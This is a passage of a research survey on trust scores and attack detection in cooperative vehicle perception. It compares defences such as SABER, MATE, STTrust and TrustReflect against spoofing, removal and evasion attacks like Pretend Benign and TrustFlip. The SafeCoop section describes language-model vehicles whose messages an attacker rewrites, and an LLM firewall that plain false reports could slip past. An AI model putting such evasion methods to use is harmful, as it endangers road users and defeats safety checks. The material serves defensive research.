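A cumulative-sum test decides when to open a record. A frame counts as suspicious if the sender omits a known object that it declares it can see, or if it reports a box that matches no established track. For each pair of sender and object, SABER keeps a running total S:

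S ← max(0, S + ln(p₁/p₀)) after a suspicious frame

S ← max(0, S + ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))) after an ordinary frame

Here p₀ is how often honest vehicles produce suspicious frames, and p₁ is the higher rate the test should detect. If p₀ is 0.1 and p₁ is 0.5, a suspicious frame adds 1.61 and an ordinary one subtracts 0.59. With a threshold of 4, three suspicious frames in a row open a record, while three ordinary frames cancel a single error. Liu and colleagues set the actual thresholds on attack-free data so that only a chosen share of honest histories would trigger the test. They also ignore objects far from every vehicle, where honest detectors make most of their mistakes.

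Once a record is open, SABER compares the sender with a reference *q*, the probability that the object exists according to the other vehicles. To calculate *q*, SABER leaves out the sender's own reports and any influence they had on trust in the other vehicles. In the lorry example, the phantom had a trust of 0.35 after ten frames with A's reports included, but it has only 1/18, or 0.06, from B and C alone.

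The sender's agreement with the reference is *q* if it reports the object and 1 − *q* if it does not. The weight of this evidence is

w = λ × |2q − 1|

so the evidence counts fully when the other vehicles are sure and not at all when *q* is 0.5. With A's reports included, the weight would be 0.31λ. Without them it is 0.89λ.

The multiplier λ offsets forgetting, which limits how far trust can fall. Suppose a record starts with 1.6 for the sender and 0.4 against it, and evidence added later fades by a fifth in each frame. If every frame adds 1 to the evidence against the sender, that evidence levels off at 5.4, and trust never falls below 1.6/7, or 0.23. If λ gives the added evidence four times the weight, the total against the sender levels off at 20.4 and trust falls to 0.07. When SABER opens a record, it also adds the recent contradictions that led it to do so, which it has stored, so trust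 starts to fall without waiting for new ones.

Finally, the lowest open record caps the sender's overall trust. If A has a pooled trust of 0.99 and a record of 0.07 for the side road, its overall trust is 0.07. SABER flags any vehicle whose overall trust is below 0.1. It lifts the cap once the sender has agreed with the others about the object for long enough.

Judging a vehicle by its worst record can wrongly flag honest vehicles, because every additional record is another chance of a mistake. If each of 20 open records had a 0.5 per cent chance of falling too low by accident, and the errors were independent, an honest vehicle would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of being flagged. The screening stage keeps this risk down by opening few records.

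SABER works most naturally with late fusion. For intermediate fusion, the ego vehicle runs the detection head on each sender's features separately and treats the resulting boxes as that sender's reports.

### SABER against MATE, LUCIA and ROBOSAC

Liu and colleagues prepared 688 attack cases from simulated OPV2V scenes with three to five vehicles. About half were removal attacks and half were spoofing attacks. Each case had one attacker, who behaved honestly for ten frames and then attacked one, two or three objects for ten frames. They fixed the trust thresholds at 0.1 for SABER and LUCIA and 0.8 for MATE. For intermediate fusion, they used PGD, SOMBRA and the data-fabrication attack of Zhang and colleagues.

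The table gives results at the end of an attack on one object. The last two columns show the percentage of attackers flagged and the percentage of honest vehicles flagged.

| Attack | LUCIA: ROC-AUC | MATE: ROC-AUC | SABER: ROC-AUC | MATE: flagged | SABER: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion, removal | – | 0.939 | 0.984 | 97 / 15 | 90 / 3.5 |
| Late fusion, spoofing | – | 0.531 | 0.958 | 11 / 10 | 100 / 5.6 |
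| PGD, removal | 0.529 | 0.784 | 0.819 | 77 / 26 | 49 / 1.3 |
| PGD, spoofing | 0.468 | 0.575 | 0.819 | 27 / 21 | 56 / 1.4 |
| Data fabrication, removal | 0.522 | 0.872 | 0.963 | 95 / 26 | 86 / 1.3 |
| Data fabrication, spoofing | 0.491 | 0.629 | 0.966 | 34 / 21 | 88 / 1.4 |
| SOMBRA, removal | 0.993 | 0.897 | 0.965 | 97 / 27 | 86 / 1.6 |

SABER improved most over MATE on spoofing, by 0.427 in late fusion and 0.337 in intermediate fusion. MATE performed close to chance on late-fusion spoofing, and LUCIA performed close to chance on every attack except SOMBRA, where it outperformed all the other methods. SOMBRA disturbs the whole feature map, which LUCIA's comparison detects easily, while the other attacks change only the area around the target. ROBOSAC caught fewer than 5 per cent of these attackers, because one changed object barely affects its comparison of whole scenes.

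SABER's main practical advantage is its low rate of false alarms. Before any attack began, it flagged at most 1.5 per cent of vehicles, while MATE and LUCIA flagged between 22 and 28 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the difference, because MATE and LUCIA are designed to adjust weights gradually, and Liu and colleagues added the thresholds. However, SABER also beat MATE in every test on ROC-AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. SABER's weakest results were against PGD, partly because the detection rates include failed attacks and PGD created the intended phantom in only 32 per cent of cases.

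Dilution does not fully explain MATE's failures. It should affect removal as much as spoofing, yet in late fusion MATE distinguished honest vehicles very well from attackers who hid one object. Liu and colleagues suggest that MATE also struggles with spoofing because a new phantom has no history to contradict the attacker, whose own reports then make the phantom more credible. They removed one part of SABER at a time, and the results suggest that excluding the sender's own reports matters a great deal. With one shared record per sender instead of separate ones, SABER still caught 69 per cent of removal attackers and 75 per cent of spoofing attackers in late fusion. When the reference included the sender's own reports, SABER caught 6 per cent of removal attackers and no spoofing attackers. Part of that drop occurs because the change shifts the whole scale of trust scores while the threshold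 stays at 0.1. But even with thresholds adjusted to catch at least 90 per cent of attackers, both reduced versions flagged more honest vehicles than the full version.

### How long a lie has to last

Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the attack. The table shows the percentages of attackers and honest vehicles that SABER flagged, again with one target.

| Attack | 5 frames | 7 frames | 10 frames | 20 frames |
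|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion, removal | 75 / 3.1 | 89 / 2.8 | 90 / 3.5 | 93 / 6.8 |
| Late fusion, spoofing | 1 / 0.6 | 27 / 5.0 | 100 / 5.6 | 98 / 7.5 |
| Data fabrication, removal | 87 / 2.2 | 87 / 2.4 | 86 / 1.3 | 87 / 1.3 |
| Data fabrication, spoofing | 83 / 1.2 | 86 / 0.4 | 88 / 1.4 | 93 / 1.7 |

The second row shows that SABER can miss most attackers even when the ROC-AUC is high. After five frames of late-fusion spoofing, the ROC-AUC was already 0.948, so most attackers had less trust than most honest vehicles. But hardly any had fallen below the threshold of 0.1, and SABER flagged only 1 per cent of them. A higher threshold would have caught more attackers but caused more false alarms. At ten frames a second, the phantom would stay in the fused scene for half a second to a second before the ego vehicle rejected its sender.

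Attacks of one or two frames may end before SABER opens a record. An attacker can also switch from one object to another so that no record collects enough evidence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. These gaps are less serious if a tracker ignores brief errors, because an attacker then has to persist to have any effect.

The choice of test cases also favoured SABER. At least two honest vehicles could see every spoofed position throughout the attack, so honest observations were always available for the reference. If only one honest vehicle can see the side road, its reports conflict with the attacker's, and leaving out the sender's own reports does not settle which vehicle is right. If no honest vehicle can see it, there is no reference. The tests also never had more than one attacker. The team reset all trust records after 30 frames, so the tests do not show how a record changes over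 a longer journey.

A sender's declaration of what it can see is another weak point. The threat model lets the attacker falsify this declaration, but the tests kept it the same with and without the attack. Liu and colleagues also exclude from the threat model a vehicle that hides an object by falsely declaring the area out of view. They argue that such a vehicle withholds information rather than supplying a false observation. If A sees a real car in the side road but declares the road out of view, SABER doesn't count this against A, and the ego vehicle still has no information that the car is there.

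## 2025–2026: when agreement is poor evidence of honesty

Most of the trust scores described so far treat disagreement with the ego vehicle or other collaborators as a sign of dishonesty. Disagreement is useful evidence only if liars disagree more often than honest vehicles do. Suppose a check flags 90 per cent of liars and 10 per cent of honest vehicles, so it is nine times as likely to flag a liar as an honest vehicle. If liars learn to agree, so that the check flags only 10 per cent of them, a flag no longer helps distinguish them from honest vehicles. The same is true if an attacker makes honest vehicles disagree so often that the check flags 90 per cent of them too. Researchers demonstrated both kinds of attack in 2025 and 2026.

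### Why the most useful messages are the hardest to check

The first kind exploits what Lin and colleagues call verification asymmetry. The ego vehicle gains the most from messages about places it cannot see, but it is also least able to check those messages.

Suppose the ego vehicle detects 95 per cent of real cars in open view but only 10 per cent of those behind the lorry. In open view, only 5 per cent of vehicle A's true reports would reveal a car the ego vehicle had missed. If A reports a car there and the ego vehicle detects nothing, that is strong evidence against the report, because the ego vehicle would rarely miss a real car. Behind the lorry, 90 per cent of A's true reports would reveal a missed car, but detecting nothing is almost no evidence against A, because the ego vehicle would usually miss a real car there.

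CAD, MATE and SABER fill this gap with other vehicles' observations, but only where an honest vehicle can see.

### Pretend Benign: agreement where the ego vehicle can check

Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Pretend Benign*, presented an attack that exploits this asymmetry. The attack largely preserves the ego vehicle's confident detections and concentrates its changes where the ego vehicle is unsure or cannot see, unlike earlier attacks that scattered false detections across the scene. This defeats the assumption that a dishonest vehicle will contradict the ego vehicle somewhere the ego vehicle can check.

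In November 2026, Lin and colleagues extended the attack to work without access to the ego vehicle's network. They tested both versions against ROBOSAC and their own consistency check, FLD. The table shows AP at 0.5 overlap without a defence, and the share of attacks in which each defence accepted the attacker. The ego vehicle used the PointPillars detector with V2VNet.

| Dataset | Version | AP, honest messages | AP, attacked | Passed ROBOSAC (%) | Passed FLD (%) |
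|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V | Original | 0.91 | 0.53 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| OPV2V | Extended | 0.91 | 0.61 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| V2XSet | Original | 0.86 | 0.56 | 96.1 | 92.5 |
| V2XSet | Extended | 0.86 | 0.76 | 96.1 | 82.1 |
| V2V4Real | Original | 0.53 | 0.32 | 98.5 | 85.7 |
| V2V4Real | Extended | 0.53 | 0.35 | 97.8 | 100.0 |

PGD and C&W never passed either defence in the same tests. The abstract's claim of rates "approaching 100%" for the extended attack fits most of these results, but FLD stopped nearly one in five of these attacks on V2XSet. The extended attack also did less damage than the original, especially on V2XSet. It was much faster, taking 40 to 56 milliseconds per message rather than one to five seconds, so it could fit within a lidar cycle.

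A defence that accepts the attacker can do more harm than no defence. With attentive fusion, the original attack reduced AP to 0.62 when the ego vehicle used every message and to 0.46 when it used ROBOSAC. ROBOSAC probably accepted groups that included the attacker and left out honest vehicles. In tests by He and colleagues, who did not design the attack, ROBOSAC gave some protection with Where2comm, so the near-total failure may not extend to every network.

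The supplement to *Pretend Benign* (2025) reports similar success rates on the real-road V2V4Real data, at 98 per cent against ROBOSAC and 83 per cent against FLD. Without a defence, however, AP fell much further, from 0.55 to 0.15. The attack's success at passing as honest therefore varied less than the damage it did.

The extended attack depends heavily on what the other vehicles share. When the attacker had only its own observations and the vehicles' relative positions, 37.3 per cent of attacks passed FLD on OPV2V, down from 97.6 per cent, and AP under attack rose from 0.61 to 0.82.

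### Data shared for checking can help an attacker

The occupancy maps that vehicles broadcast for CAD let honest vehicles check one another, but they also show every participant which areas none of them can see. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could use this information to choose where and when to lie.

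In simulated scenes with three to five vehicles, CAD's success rate was 83.5 per cent against the earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues and 32.0 per cent against spoofing. The "up to 62%" reduction in the abstract is the relative fall between these two rates. CAD's true-positive rate, which the paper reports separately, fell less, from 71.2 to 58.7 per cent, while its false-positive rate rose from 0.8 to 9.1 per cent.

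CAD's success rate against removal attacks fell only from 90.1 to 78.2 per cent. One likely reason is that an attacker can place a phantom wherever the maps are blank, but can't choose the position of a real car, which an honest vehicle may already have marked as occupied.

Keeping the maps private would not solve the problem. ROBOSAC, CP-Guard and GCP do not share them, and their success rates against the same spoofing attack were only 13 to 17 per cent. CAD lost much of its advantage but still performed better than all three.

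### False features that look normal

LUCIA relies on an attacker's feature map standing out from the others. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, using vehicles that run different networks and translate one another's features into a common form. Translation did not stop attacks. On STAMP, one of the translation systems, attacks reduced AP at 0.5 overlap from 0.899 to 0.063 in simulated scenes.

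The test against LUCIA is more relevant to trust. The attack succeeded in removing objects 32.5 per cent of the time when it kept its messages close to the normal range of features. Without that constraint, LUCIA's filter detected the changes and the rate fell to 2.0 per cent. This suggests LUCIA's strong performance against SOMBRA is partly due to how unusual SOMBRA's features are. Two of the researchers had also worked on LUCIA.

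### STTrust: agreement with a sender's own past

Pretend Benign's designers also proposed a defence, STTrust, in the November 2026 paper. It assumes that an attacker who agrees with the ego vehicle in one frame will still be inconsistent from frame to frame, with objects that appear, jump or vanish. STTrust makes three checks on each sender:

1. It compares the places where the sender's features and the ego vehicle's features indicate an object. The two sets must overlap by more than 0.1, and the features they share must be similar.
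2. It compares the sender's map of likely objects with the same sender's previous map, after correcting for the movement of the ego vehicle and the objects. An overlap of at least 0.45 is good, 0.30 or less is a serious anomaly, and anything between is a mild one.
3. It updates the sender's trust score and a tally of recent anomalies.

A new sender starts with a trust of 0 and gains 0.2 for each consecutive good frame, so at ten frames a second it contributes nothing for about the first half second. Later, a mild anomaly subtracts 0.1 from its trust and a serious one subtracts 0.5. The tally covers the last 11 observations, with one point for a mild anomaly and two for a serious one. Two points suspend the sender until it has produced four good frames in a row and its trust is at least 0.8. Twenty points exclude it permanently.

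The next table shows what the second and third checks added on simulated OPV2V data.

| Checks used | Original attack rejected (%) | Extended attack rejected (%) | Honest messages accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Nearly 100 |
| Current frame and motion | 80.3 | 38.5 | 94–96 |
| All three | 99.9 | 95.1 | About 70 |

The full method detects over 90 per cent of these attacks, as the paper claims, but it also rejects about three in ten honest messages. Most of those rejections come from the third check, because small anomalies add up. If an honest vehicle had a 5 per cent chance of a mild anomaly in each frame, independent of the other frames, about 10 per cent of its 11-frame windows would contain at least two anomalies.

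Losing these messages had little effect on average accuracy. Against the original attack on OPV2V, STTrust raised AP at 0.5 overlap from 0.53 to 0.88, compared with 0.89 for perfect rejection of the attacker. Other honest vehicles probably saw most of the same objects. The loss would matter more if the rejected vehicle were the only one with a view of the side road.

STTrust helps less when attacks are rare. When the attacker falsified one frame in five, AP at 0.7 overlap was 0.79 without a defence and 0.78 with STTrust, averaged over six networks. The average shows that rejecting honest messages can cancel the gain from rejecting false ones, though it does not show how much harm the falsified frames could do.

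The test on recorded data cannot show whether STTrust preserves useful collaboration. STTrust matched the score for ideal rejection under all three versions of the attack tested, but the V2V4Real dataset has only two cars, so ideal rejection leaves the ego vehicle with only its own sensors. A rule that rejected every message would have achieved the same score. The ego vehicle also scored slightly higher alone than with honest messages, at 0.55 compared with 0.53.

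Position errors caused many more false rejections. When random errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, STTrust accepted only 4.4 per cent of honest messages, and at 0.5 metres it accepted none. Lin and colleagues consider this reasonable because misplaced messages added little, and AP matched the score for ideal rejection. But that score was 0.57 in every test with larger position errors or any heading error, which would be surprising if it included honest messages with such different errors. It may be the ego vehicle's score without shared messages, in which case the match is little evidence of whether the rejected messages were useful.

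The same team designed Pretend Benign, FLD and STTrust, and its analysis of STTrust's thresholds used the same attack and dataset as the main tests. The team also tested an attacker that kept its changes more similar from frame to frame, and STTrust still rejected at least 98.5 per cent of the attacker's messages. Lin and colleagues caution that this result does not show that STTrust can stop every attack designed to look consistent over time. A phantom that moves smoothly could be harder to catch, as with GCP.

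STTrust also needs to recognise a sender over time. Unless the ego vehicle can link a sender's old certificate to its new one, an excluded attacker can start afresh and an honest vehicle has to earn trust again. The supplement to *Pretend Benign* suggests another approach, in which trusted agents help check places where the ego vehicle is uncertain. This would address the asymmetry directly, provided a trusted vehicle or roadside unit can see the place.

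### TrustFlip: an honest vehicle that disagrees

TrustFlip, which Liu and colleagues published in May 2026, attacks the other assumption, that honest vehicles agree. The attacker places an object on the road. A lidar detector recognises it from some angles but misses it from others, so one honest vehicle reports nothing while the others report an object. The defence then flags the vehicle that disagrees, although nobody has sent a false message or compromised a vehicle.

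Liu and colleagues inserted simulated versions of such objects into OPV2V scenes and into the real lidar recordings of V2X-Real. The next table shows how often each defence flagged the targeted honest vehicle, for the shape that worked best against that defence. The MATE figures are percentages of ten-frame scenarios, and the others are percentages of frames. The last column adds TrustReflect, the remedy in the same paper.

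| Defence and network | Dataset | No such object (%) | With the object (%) | With the object and TrustReflect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, PointPillars | OPV2V | 12.9 | 87.8 | 28.6 |
| MADE, attentive fusion | OPV2V | 9.9 | 52.1 | 9.2 |
| LUCIA, Where2comm | OPV2V | 36.6 | 57.5 | 10.3 |
| MATE, PointPillars | V2X-Real | 27.8 | 55.2 | 24.6 |
| MADE, attentive fusion | V2X-Real | 9.3 | 44.4 | 10.0 |
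| LUCIA, attentive fusion | V2X-Real | 29.6 | 40.3 | 8.3 |

The headline figure of 87.76 per cent is MATE's result on OPV2V. Part of it would have happened anyway, since MATE flagged the same vehicle in 12.93 per cent of scenarios without the object. The effect on MATE was smaller on V2X-Real, where noisier detections interrupted the evidence against the target and also caused more false alarms when there was no attack. CAD reported a conflict at the object's location in about half of frames on OPV2V.

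MATE's memory makes the problem worse. A vehicle that cannot detect an object from its angle will miss it in every frame, so its honest error looks as persistent as a deliberate lie. Judging from its design, SABER may be especially vulnerable, because it caps trust in a vehicle at that vehicle's worst record for any one object.

The reported loss of up to 6.0 points of AP is harder to attribute to lost trust because it comes from LUCIA with attentive fusion, where the share of frames in which LUCIA flagged the target rose by only about one percentage point. Smaller changes in the weight given to the target vehicle and the difficulty of detecting the object may both have contributed. The evidence is clearer for MADE, where AP fell by 5.8 points when the flagging rate rose from 9.9 to 52.1 per cent. For comparison, excluding the target from every frame of ordinary OPV2V scenes lowered AP by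 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on the network.

### What the team tested with real lidar

Liu and colleagues built full-size versions of two of their three shapes by hand and scanned them with a real lidar on a closed road, with every vehicle stationary. A PointPillars detector missed both shapes when they were scanned from behind but detected a vehicle when they were scanned from the side. This supports the basic mechanism, because it shows that real lidar scans of the same object can differ enough between two angles to change the detector's result.

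However, these were the shapes before the team optimised them. The team built the optimised shapes, including the one behind the 87.76 per cent figure, only as 1:35 scale models, and scanned them with a second lidar to show that their reflections behaved as intended. No physical test had several moving vehicles exchange messages while a defence assigned trust, so all the flagging rates come from simulated objects.

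### TrustReflect: leaving disputed places out

TrustReflect lets each vehicle declare where its own view may be unreliable. The vehicle runs the deployed defence on its own output. If it disagrees with the majority about a place for two frames in a row, it marks that place as uncertain in later messages. Receivers then leave the place out when they calculate trust, so one disputed object does not count against the vehicle's other observations.

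TrustReflect reduced TrustFlip's success rate by 35 to 100 per cent in relative terms. It brought MADE back to about its normal false-alarm rate and nearly eliminated the conflicts in CAD. But MATE still flagged the target in 28.6 per cent of OPV2V scenarios, more than twice the rate with neither the object nor TrustReflect. TrustReflect also reduced false alarms when there was no attack, from 37 to 11 per cent for LUCIA with Where2comm. With MATE, its effect on AP was mixed, and some scores fell slightly.

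The remedy relies on the sender to describe its own uncertainty. Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker gains nothing by marking a false report as uncertain, because receivers also leave the marked area out of fusion. This prevents the attacker from adding a phantom there. But, as with SABER, an attacker can still withhold a report of a real car without losing trust, here by marking the car's location as uncertain. Their threat model excludes such strategic omissions.

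### Sensitivity and wrongful blame

A defence that reacts strongly to one missing object can catch an attacker who hides it, but can also flag an honest vehicle that failed to detect it. Liu and colleagues call this the sensitivity-attribution dilemma. MATE did both. In the later SABER tests, it flagged 97 per cent of late-fusion attackers who hid one object. In an idealised TrustFlip test, the team deleted one object from an honest vehicle's detections, and MATE flagged that vehicle 98 per cent of the time.

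These rates are similar because a vehicle that hides a car and a vehicle that cannot detect it both report nothing at that location, so no threshold applied to the reports alone can separate them. ROBOSAC compares whole scenes, which lets it avoid most wrongful blame but also makes it miss most lies about a single object. Stronger averaging in LUCIA makes a similar trade-off and reduces the number of honest vehicles it flags under TrustFlip.

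Wrongful blame matters more when attackers are rare, because honest vehicles then make up a larger share of those flagged. Suppose one collaborator in a hundred is an attacker who hides an object. At the late-fusion rates from the SABER tests, MATE would flag 97 per cent of attackers and 15 per cent of honest vehicles, so only about 6 per cent of the vehicles it flagged would be attackers. SABER would flag 90 per cent of attackers and 3.5 per cent of honest vehicles, which would raise that share to about 21 per cent.

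That may be acceptable if the ego vehicle responds to a flag by ignoring one disputed report, but much less so if it excludes the flagged vehicle entirely or reports it to a misbehaviour authority. After ignoring the report, the ego vehicle still doesn't know whether there is a car on the side road, so it would have to approach as though there might be.

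## 2025–2026: effects on driving decisions

Most of the tests so far measured which objects the ego vehicle detected, but not what it did next. A detection score is an uncertain guide to safety. A phantom car three lanes away lowers average precision (AP) but may not affect the drive. An error in a neighbouring car's position can also cause an emergency stop without changing AP. For example, if the ego vehicle places a 1.8-metre-wide car half a metre to one side, the detected box still overlaps the true one by 57 per cent, so it counts as correct at the 0.5 threshold.

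### Measuring what the vehicle does

An open-loop test compares a system's planned path with a recorded one, and no vehicle drives the plan. *Defer to Plan* (2026), which combines a vehicle's data with data from roadside sensors, used this kind of test. At the highest level of position noise tested, the average gap between the planned and recorded paths grew from 0.599 to 0.623 metres. With messages 600 milliseconds late, it grew by 2.3 per cent. These changes are small, but an average cannot show whether one of the plans would have led to a crash.

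In a closed-loop test, like Coopernaut's, the system drives the simulated car itself. Many such tests in CARLA use the driving score, which *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines as

driving score = percentage of the route completed × penalty

The penalty starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a fixed factor, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 80 per cent of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6. A car that hits nothing but stops for good after a third of the route scores 33.3. Readers therefore need the collision counts to interpret the score.

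V2Xverse, a CARLA platform for testing vehicles that share data, has 67 routes and 24 types of dangerous scenario, such as a pedestrian who walks out from behind a vehicle. It can also delay messages and add position errors. *Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving* (2024) introduced it together with CoDriving, a system that chooses which data to share according to the ego vehicle's planned path. Where2comm requests data wherever the ego vehicle has detected nothing, but CoDriving's request for each cell is

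request = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where *d* is the cell's distance from the planned path and σ sets how quickly the request falls with distance. Collaborators send the cells where this request multiplied by their own confidence is highest. This directs bandwidth to the places where a missed object would be most dangerous. However, collaborators need the request map to choose the cells, so an attacker among them could learn where a false object would do the most harm.

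### Trust-MARL: trust in how others drive

*Trust-MARL* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train automated cars to handle motorway merging. Each car keeps a trust value between 0 and 1 for every nearby vehicle, including those with human drivers. The value estimates how cooperatively the other vehicle drives, not whether its messages are true.

Trust starts at 0.5, and after each interaction the car updates it:

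T ← 0.4 × T + 0.6 × b

Here *b* is 1 if the other vehicle's action helped the car achieve its goal, for instance by opening a gap, and 0 if it did not. One unhelpful action lowers trust from 0.5 to 0.2, and one helpful action then raises it to 0.68. Only 6 per cent of the original value remains after three updates, a much shorter memory than MATE's or SABER's.

Trust affects the reward that each car receives:

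R = (1 − λ) × (own reward) + λ × (neighbours' reward)

λ = (T − 0.4) / 0.6, limited to between 0 and 1

The neighbours' reward is an average weighted by trust. Suppose a car has one neighbour, which it trusts at 0.8, so λ, the weight on the neighbour's reward, is 0.67. If the car's own reward is −2 and the neighbour's is −5, the car's total reward is −4. The car can therefore raise its total reward by making the merge easier for the neighbour. If trust is 0.4 or lower, only the car's own reward counts.

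A car's own reward falls by 1 when the car is less than four metres from the vehicle ahead. It also falls with jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and with any difference between the car's speed and 30 metres per second. Pan and colleagues weighted these terms equally, so driving too close lowers the reward no more than driving one metre per second too slowly, which seems a weak incentive for safety.

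Trust also determines how the car chooses its manoeuvre. If its trust in the other vehicle is 0.4 or higher, the car invites that vehicle to cooperate. If the other vehicle is automated and accepts, the two choose the actions with the best joint payoff. Otherwise, the car estimates how likely the other vehicle is to accelerate, keep its speed, slow down or change lane, and picks the action with the best expected payoff for itself.

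The team tested the method in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on a two-lane motorway with a slip road. At 900 vehicles an hour, with every vehicle automated, Trust-MARL reduced the collision rate from 5.2 per cent under fixed merging rules to 2.5 per cent, and average travel time from 780 to 700 seconds. These collision rates are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting real crashes, since simulated human drivers had conflicts in 10.5 per cent of merges at the same density.

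It is unclear how much of the improvement came from trust. Pan and colleagues tested a version without trust that kept the learning and the game theory, but their table gives the full method the smallest reduction in collisions, 1.2 per cent compared with 1.5 per cent without trust. In the text, they treat 1.2 per cent as the collision rate itself, which would favour trust but conflicts with the 2.5 per cent they report elsewhere for dense traffic.

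The automated cars in the tests exchanged information about their movements ten times a second, and none of the messages were false. Pan and colleagues did not test deceptive agents that exploit the trust mechanism, which they leave to future work. The short memory could make such deception easy, because a car could regain its neighbours' trust by giving way once.

### Merging with faulty observations

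Even when no vehicle is dishonest, one car's faulty observation can disrupt cars that did not receive it. In *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) describe a merge in which a car misjudges a neighbour's position and slows down to give way. A third car has accurate data, but its training never included a car slowing down at this point, so its response is unpredictable.

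Shi and colleagues trained the cars alongside a network that creates faults. The simulation randomly picks a car and the neighbour it will misobserve. Within a fixed limit, the network then chooses the error in the neighbour's position or speed that will cause the most disruption. Because real vehicles move smoothly, each car can learn to detect such errors from its memory of recent observations. It also learns to estimate the true values, and it chooses its acceleration using the original observation, the estimate and the predicted probability of a fault.

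According to the paper's abstract, the method brought safety and efficiency in a simulated merge close to the levels achieved without faults. Like GCP's motion check, it could miss an error that looks smooth and plausible.

### SafeCoop: messages in ordinary language

*SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies vehicles that exchange sentences instead of features or boxes. Each vehicle uses a language model that also accepts images, and sends a message describing the scene, nearby objects, its destination and its intentions, along with its position, speed and heading. The receiver has to translate phrases such as "from the left" into its own point of view. A language model extracts each object's distance and angle, ordinary geometry converts them, and the model rewrites the sentence.

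The team corrupted messages in four ways:

- **Lost messages.** The attacker blocks some or all of the communication.
- **Late or repeated messages.** The content is genuine but out of date.
- **False content.** A language model rewrites the message, for example to remove an object or to describe fog as clear weather. The attacker can also change the sender's position, speed or heading.
- **False identities.** The attacker invents extra vehicles that support another attack.

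SafeCoop's defence gives each sender three scores from 1 to 5, which Gao and colleagues call trust scores even though a higher score means more suspicion. The first comes from a "firewall" that checks the message for harmful or malicious content. The second comes from a perception check that compares the sender's description with the ego vehicle's own observations, allowing for differences in viewpoint and blocked views. Each of these two scores is the highest given to any part of the message. The third comes from a consensus check, which averages ratings for agreement among all the vehicles, agreement with the ego vehicle and consistency with the sender's earlier messages.

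SafeCoop then averages the scores from the three stages and excludes a sender whose average is above 2.5. This makes it hard for one stage alone to exclude a sender. If the perception check gives the maximum of 5 and the other two give 1, the average is 2.33 and the ego vehicle accepts the message.

The defence uses GPT-4.1 with written instructions. The team did not train it on driving or attacks, and set the equal weights and the threshold by hand.

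Gao and colleagues tested SafeCoop in 32 CARLA scenarios, each with four connected vehicles. The table shows the main results.

| Messages | Defence | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Vehicle collisions | Pedestrian collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | No | 55.9 | 72.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| None | No | 34.7 | 55.7 | 1.04 | 0.65 |
| Some lost | No | 39.6 | 58.0 | 1.49 | 0.88 |
| Late or repeated | No | 42.3 | 58.1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
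| Late or repeated | Yes | 46.3 | 57.3 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| False content | No | 30.3 | 42.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| False content | Yes | 51.3 | 62.5 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| False content and identities | No | 35.1 | 49.3 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| False content and identities | Yes | 52.6 | 65.3 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The 69.15 per cent improvement reported in SafeCoop's abstract is the relative rise in driving score under false content, from 30.3 to 51.3. Compared with honest messages, false content barely increased vehicle collisions but sharply reduced how much of the route the vehicles completed. SafeCoop's gain under this attack therefore came mostly from helping vehicles get further along their routes.

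SafeCoop was less impressive at detecting corrupted senders. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 67.3 per cent for false content with false identities, 62.3 per cent for false content alone and 33.4 per cent for late or repeated messages. If precision and recall were both 67 per cent, about a third of the senders it flagged would be honest, and it would miss about a third of the corrupted ones.

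The firewall alone provided most of the benefit against false content with false identities, raising the driving score from 35.1 to 49.3. This suggests that many of the false messages contained suspicious wording. A plain false report that the side road was empty would be much harder for the firewall to detect. Against late or repeated messages, the firewall alone scored 41.0, slightly worse than no defence.

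SafeCoop was also too slow for real-time driving. Its checks took 0.98 seconds with GPT-4.1, during which a car travelling at 10 metres per second would cover almost 10 metres. Gao and colleagues put the real-time requirement at 20 to 500 milliseconds. The simulator paused until every model had finished, so the driving scores do not reflect this delay. Gemini 2.5 Flash was faster and more accurate, with an F1 score of 74.7 per cent, but still took 0.74 seconds.

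### Moving a real car by half a metre

In May 2026, *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* showed how an attacker could affect driving by slightly changing the apparent position of a real car near the ego vehicle, without adding or removing an object. Shifting the car into the ego vehicle's lane can cause unnecessary braking, and shifting an obstacle out of the lane can delay necessary braking.

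To create the shift, the attacker calculates what lidar would record if the car were in the false position, then converts the result into features. Honest vehicles still report the car's true position, so on simulated data the attacker multiplies its own features by two or three to outweigh theirs. A small neural network then refines the attacker's features. The process takes about 36 milliseconds, which fits within a lidar cycle.

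The effect grows as the ego vehicle processes the data, because a prediction network uses the car's track to estimate where that car will go. In the tests, shifts of up to 0.5 metres per frame over three frames produced a tracking error of about 1.4 metres. This typically led to an average prediction error of three to five metres over the next two seconds.

The team first tested the attack on datasets in which the ego vehicle could not react. It counted a case as dangerous if the predicted gap between the two vehicles fell below three metres, close enough to trigger emergency braking. On simulated OPV2V data, between 19 and 50 per cent of cases were dangerous, depending on the network and what the attacker knew. The abstract's "up to 50%" is the top of this simulated range. On the real-road V2X-Real data, 7 to 11 per cent of cases were dangerous.

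In the closed-loop tests, the ego vehicle drove in CARLA with one collaborator, the attacker. When the attacker shifted a car into the ego vehicle's lane, the ego vehicle braked unnecessarily on 9 of 12 clear roads. It slowed by an average of 11.7 kilometres per hour, about half its speed, within a second.

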